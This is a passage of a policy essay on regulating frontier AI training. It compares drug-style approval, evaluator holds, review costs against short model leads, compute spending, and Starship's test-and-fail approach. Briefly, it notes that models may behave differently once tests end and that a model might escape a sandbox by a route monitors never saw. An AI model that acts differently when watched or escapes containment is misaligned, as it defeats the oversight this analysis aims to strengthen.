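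Supporters see this incentive as the main advantage. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies produce evidence and obey the law because they can't enter the market otherwise, whereas large technology companies often treat fines as a budget item. Independent verification would also free outsiders from relying on a developer's account of its own tests. Some proposals cover development as well as release. A 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by the AI Now Institute, suggests a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop it.

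However, *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier AI, concedes that a company might falsify its test data. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to do the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a survey of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. The FDA could no longer withhold approval because the drugs were already on sale, so a regulator should demand the evidence it needs before it gives permission.

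Critics object that AI has no agreed endpoint, the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a product passes. Drug regulators know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of such well-defined risks in AI is perhaps the most important obstacle. Testers who attack a model tend to look for dangers people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the regulator of the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the same problem, as its stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

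A company can run far more test episodes on a model than a drug trial has patients, but a clean result means little if the model behaves differently after the test, or if nobody thought to test for the harm that occurs. As with safety cases, this objection is much weaker for containment, which a regulator could test against limits set in advance.

Models also change after approval. A customer can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell ask at what point the result should count as a new product. The FDA partly addresses this for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers get a plan for specified future changes approved along with the device. An AI regulator could similarly approve a checkpoint, a set of tools and a limited range of updates. This wouldn't work for published weights, which anyone can modify without telling the regulator.

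Finding expert staff is also difficult, because many of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies that do it. Governments have built large inspection services before. The US had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite. But banks report hundreds of indicators every quarter, while AI developers document their models inconsistently and have reasons to withhold information. An AI regulator would need access to company records as well as enough skilled staff.

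The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval because it expects political interference and rules that favour established companies. Yet it considers the informal process behind the Fable order worse, since a regulator acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic, which had more at stake, disagrees with Cato about how much power the government should have. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

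Strict rules in one country could drive developers to another. Carpenter and Ezell point out that with drugs, Europe instead moved towards the stricter US rules. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a country can protect its patients by controlling which drugs are sold there, but sales controls wouldn't stop an AI agent trained abroad from breaking into its computers.

Drug regulation took decades to develop. The US law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. The US began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter rules, but warn that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to recover and learn.

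Much of this debate concerns release, but harm can begin earlier. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually does no harm on the shelf, whereas someone can steal an unreleased model. They therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs, which companies that rent out computing power may be able to detect. The FDA's 30-day review before a first human trial would suit training runs better than its final approval. A developer could submit its forecast, containment tests and stopping thresholds, then start after a fixed period unless the regulator ordered a hold. The regulator would have to decide only whether the run was contained well enough to begin, which wouldn't require a complete test of the model's safety.

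### What a company has to arrange for itself

Without such a regulator, the company has to use a contract to give someone outside it the power to refuse. It can give an embedded evaluator the right to hold a run for a limited time, say 72 hours, before the model first gets access to a live outside service. In the $200 million example, a 72-hour hold would cost at most $6.7 million in idle computing, and less if the cluster could do other work. Only the board committee should be able to lift the hold early, and it should have to explain why in writing. The company's own safety reviewers would keep their veto.

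The evaluators also need protection from the company that pays them. A multi-year contract with a fee that doesn't depend on their conclusions would help. Five evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million a year, a little more than one day of the example run. They should have access to raw logs and failed tests as well as the finished safety case, and permission to tell the public if the company withdraws that access.

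Companies could also agree on a minimum standard of evidence and share anonymised reports of failed safeguards through the Frontier Model Forum. Agreeing to delay launches together would be harder, because competition law may treat it as collusion. A company that wants its rivals to wait too will probably need to ask for legislation.

All these arrangements are weaker than a regulator's refusal, because the company can end them. It can make that harder by publishing the evaluator's powers before the run and requiring a public vote of the board to change them. Managers who wanted to ignore a hold would then have to explain themselves to customers, employees and investors while the run was still under way.

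## Using the next run as the test

Much of the argument against long reviews in AI depends on how soon the next model will follow. If a run disappoints, the team can correct the mistake in the next one and may see the result before a slow committee would have finished reviewing the first. Drug developers can't work this way because they seldom get a second try within the same decade.

### How long an attempt takes

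A drug spends about ten years in clinical development. A chip respin takes roughly half a year, since engineers have to find the fault before the factory can make new wafers. NASA launched the first test flight of Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, in November 2022 and the second in April 2026, 41 months later. SpaceX first flew its Starship rocket in April 2023 and launched the 15th test flight in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). That is an average of about one flight every three months.

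A large training run can take months. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days. Training probably ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025, so its engineers probably knew the final training loss about five months before the public could judge the model.

Runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. Suppose a company must finish by a fixed date. If it starts later, it has less time to train, but it can use better chips and methods. If each day of training becomes more productive at a continuous rate g per year, the best run length is 1/g years. Epoch puts the annual improvement at 1.35 times for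 chips and 3 times for methods, so the limit is

1/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A 2023 essay, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, tested an earlier version of this model. The longest run in its data lasted six months, so nine months is a plausible ceiling. But developers trained on chips that were 2.5 years out of date on average, and they didn't seem to choose their start dates the way the model assumes.

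The leading model changes much faster than this. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index of model capabilities has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

The lead can change this often because several companies train at once, and because one pretraining run can provide the base model for several products. A company can put the same base model through further RL, as OpenAI planned to do after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, about nine weeks apart on average, according to Epoch's table of models. Some of them probably shared a base model. The shortest cycles are therefore probably in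 RL, where a model with tools can harm outsiders before its release.

### What a month's wait costs

Suppose each attempt takes time T and fails with probability p, and the team keeps trying until it succeeds. A review of length r before each attempt lowers the chance of failure to q. The team needs 1/(1−p) attempts on average without the review and 1/(1−q) with it, so the review saves time if

(T + r)/(1 − q) < T/(1 − p)

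which is the same as

r < T × (p − q)/(1 − p)

A review that cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 10% saves time only if it takes less than an eighth as long as an attempt. The table uses these invented chances for every field, although drugs fail much more often.

| Field | Time per attempt | Longest review that saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 10 years | 15 months |
| Artemis Moon missions | 41 months | 5 months |
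| Chip respin | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| Starship test flights | 3 months | 12 days |
| Large training run | 90 to 165 days | 11 to 21 days |

A training team can often spot a failure well before a run ends, which shortens its failed attempts. A review therefore has to be even shorter than those attempts to save time.

A delay looks longer when a company compares it with the time its model will lead. A company that waited out the full 30 days of the voluntary US review would lose 61% of a seven-week lead, whereas 30 days is only 0.8% of a ten-year drug programme.

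These two percentages measure different things, since one is a share of the period of advantage and the other is a share of development time. On either measure, a 30-day wait is a much larger share for an AI company than for a drug company. It is 18 to 33% of the development time for a run as long as GPT-4.5's. US law generally protects a new type of drug from generic copies for about five years, and 30 days is 1.6% of that period of advantage.

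Still, 61% probably overstates the loss. A model that falls to second place keeps most of its customers. Epoch also counts leads by model, so some changes at the top may involve two models from the same company. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. A reviewer can also start with early checkpoints, so that only the final tests remain between training and launch.

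The calculation also assumes that competitors don't wait. If they all wait, a typical lead still lasts seven weeks, and the main drawback is that customers get each model a month later.

The larger omission is the harm a release could do to other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day in the lead is worth $10 million to a company, so a 30-day review costs it $300 million if competitors don't wait too. If a dangerous release would do $10 billion of damage to other people, the review is worth that cost to society when it lowers the chance of such a release by more than 3 percentage points. If competitors also wait and the cost falls to $50 million, the threshold falls to half a percentage point. A short lead makes a safety gate more expensive for the company, but it doesn't reduce the damage the gate might prevent.

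### Most of the computing goes to experiments

Companies learn mostly from runs that never become products. Epoch's 2025 analysis estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final runs that produced released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this with the spending that two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public.

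| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These estimates are rough. The figure for OpenAI's spending comes from documents it shared with investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models, and falls to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out the cost of training them. Experiments tend to leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the spending.

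The estimates are consistent with companies rejecting most ideas while tests are still cheap, though they don't include the number of projects a company abandons. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one processor, according to Lourie and colleagues. At $2 an hour, testing 256 configurations costs at most about $500. A final run that used 60,000 processors for 120 days, which is within Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5, would cost about $350 million at the same price. Drug developers also lose most of their candidates early. By the FDA's figures, about 23% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach Phase 3.

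A researcher at an AI company can often drop an experiment without a formal gate, and the main spending decision is who gets processors for the next experiment. Managers who review only the final runs may see only a tenth of development spending.

### How SpaceX and NASA learn from flights

SpaceX flies Starship without a crew, mostly over the sea, and expects to lose some vehicles. On Flight 12 in May 2026, the booster could not light all the engines it needed to turn back and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico, according to Engadget's *SpaceX Starship V3's first test flight was largely successful* (2026). SpaceX had not planned to recover it. The upper stage lost one of its six engines but still followed its planned path to the Indian Ocean. The FAA required an investigation before the next flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption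 of Starship launches* (2026). The FAA closed its review 52 days after Flight 12, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026).

Flight 14 was the first to reach orbit, in September, but an engine shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short. On Flight 15 in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, after 14 orbits. The booster had ended its return burn early because of a low-fuel alarm. It steered itself away from the tower, and its flight termination system then destroyed it over the sea, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*.

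Within a day, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, blamed slightly weak engines. He proposed improving them and ending the booster's first burn about one second earlier, and said the loss wouldn't change the company's timeline, according to Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026). But on 1 December, SpaceX was still analysing the cause and had announced no date for Flight 16, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026). The boosters on Flights 12 and 15 both failed to complete their return burns, apparently for different reasons, so the company can't assume a quick fix for one cause will prevent the next failure.

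NASA had much less freedom to learn this way because its second Artemis flight was to carry people. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight, engineers found that the capsule's heat shield had lost charred material in ways they hadn't expected. The search for the cause was one reason Artemis II slipped from 2024 to 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II on Track, But NASA Awaits Starship Milestones for Artemis III* (2025). Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026) reports that the mission flew in April 2026 and took its four astronauts farther from Earth than any earlier crew. SpaceX flew Starship 11 times between the two Artemis flights.

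NASA has since changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test flight. It now plans to use the 2027 mission to practise docking with two companies' lunar landers in Earth orbit (NASA, 2026). A landing would follow in 2028, although some outside experts doubt that date, according to BOL News' *NASA outlines Artemis III test mission as 2028 moon landing target approaches*.

This programme uses both methods, since one of its landers is a version of Starship. As of 2025, NASA planned for SpaceX to land one on the Moon without a crew and launch it again before astronauts could use it. SpaceX could therefore develop the vehicle through repeated failures, but would need much stronger evidence before people boarded it.

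SpaceX's method is expensive and has safety gates. The company has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX’s upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026), and the FAA has to license its flights. An AI company that cites Starship as a reason to learn by trying needs an equivalent of the empty sea Starship flies over and its destruct system, such as a sandbox the model can't escape and a reliable way to stop it.

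### When failures are useful

Starship's test flights suggest four conditions for learning from failure. The team must have enough failures, and it must be able to see them, survive them and trace each one to a cause. The table applies these conditions to AI training.

| Condition | Small experiments | Largest runs | Rare or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Hundreds or thousands of runs a year | A few runs a year | The first case may be the disaster |
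| Visible | Loss and basic scores within hours | Loss at once, many abilities and behaviours later | Nobody may notice for weeks |
| Survivable | A run costs from a few dollars to a few million | A failure is expensive, but usually affordable | Outsiders suffer harm that nobody can undo |
| Traceable | The team can change one thing at a time | Several changes go in together | Logs may be incomplete, and the model may behave differently in a reconstruction |

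Suppose a fault spoils 5% of runs of any size. A team that trains 200 small models will see it about ten times. A company that makes three large runs a year has only a 14% chance of seeing it in that time, and its managers would learn little from three clean runs about whether the fault exists.

The cause of a failure is also harder to find in a large run. If a run includes ten new changes and its loss is worse than forecast, the team has to estimate the old recipe's result and the effect of each change. Separating these 11 unknowns takes at least 11 runs, even if the changes don't interact, which would take almost four years at three large runs a year. Small runs can separate the effects within days, but only if the fault also appears in small models.

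The next large run is often a poor test of what went wrong in the last one, because the team changes other things too. If the new run succeeds, the team may have found the real cause, or another change may have removed the problem by accident. The next generation may also be much larger. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, though GPT-5 was an exception. To test an explanation properly, engineers should return to a checkpoint from before the fault, change only the suspected cause and train long enough to see whether the fault comes back.

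The retry may have to wait for processors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic is securing more capacity because of growing demand for its models. Serving customers can take processors away from training. In an essay on whether smaller developers can catch up, Epoch AI points out that a new run takes perhaps three months, during which companies with more computing power move further ahead. A company whose large run fails may therefore go straight to a successor and never find out exactly why the run failed.

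Using the next run as the test doesn't work for harm that the company can't reverse, because one failure is already too many. A safety team can still learn from near misses, such as blocked attempts to leave a sandbox. These may be frequent enough to study, and they do little damage. But they reveal only dangers that the monitors can detect, and a successful escape may use a route that none of the blocked attempts used.

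### Post-mortems, failed runs and the queue for compute

As cycles shorten, a team has less time to understand a failure before repeating it. The FAA is studying the environmental effects of up to 100 Starship launches a year from Texas, Tesla Mag reports. At that rate, a rocket would launch every three or four days. If SpaceX kept flying during an investigation as long as the one after Flight 12, it could launch about 14 more rockets with the same fault.

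Training teams have a similar problem when they freeze the next recipe before they have finished testing the last model. They should write a first post-mortem within about a week of a failure and update it before the next freeze. The post-mortem should record the forecast, the first abnormal reading and how long the team took to act on it. It should also name the suspected cause, a test that could disprove it, and the person who will run that test. An engineer from another team should check the document, because the people who chose a recipe have a reason to blame the hardware.

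A company should keep records of failed runs where other teams can search them. Suppose five teams try the same method and it helps only one of them. If only the successful team writes up its result, a sixth team will see one success and no failures. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on work other than final runs. If 2% of that went to repeating experiments that had already failed elsewhere in the company, it wasted $90 million that year. Each record should give the model size and settings, so that an old failure doesn't rule out a method forever.

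A shared queue for processors matters for a similar reason. When teams can start new runs quickly, the shortage of processors limits them more than the wait for approval does. If each team has its own processors, the leader of a failing project gains nothing by giving them up. In a shared queue, that project has to compete with every other use, including another team's retry of a failed run.

Managers can rank requests by expected benefit per dollar of computing. Suppose a retry of a failed run costs $40 million and has a 30% chance of producing a model worth $200 million. Its expected benefit is $60 million, or $1.50 per dollar. A $2 million experiment with a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $50 million has an expected benefit of $2.50 per dollar, so it should go first. Managers should compare the estimates with the results afterwards, because teams that want processors will tend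 to exaggerate the benefits.

If a company ranks the projects in its queue only by their value to the company, safety tests and the investigation of old failures will come last. The company can reserve a fixed share of its processors for both, perhaps 5%, and lend out idle ones on condition that the borrower returns them within a day. The person who manages the queue shouldn't lead any of the projects in it.
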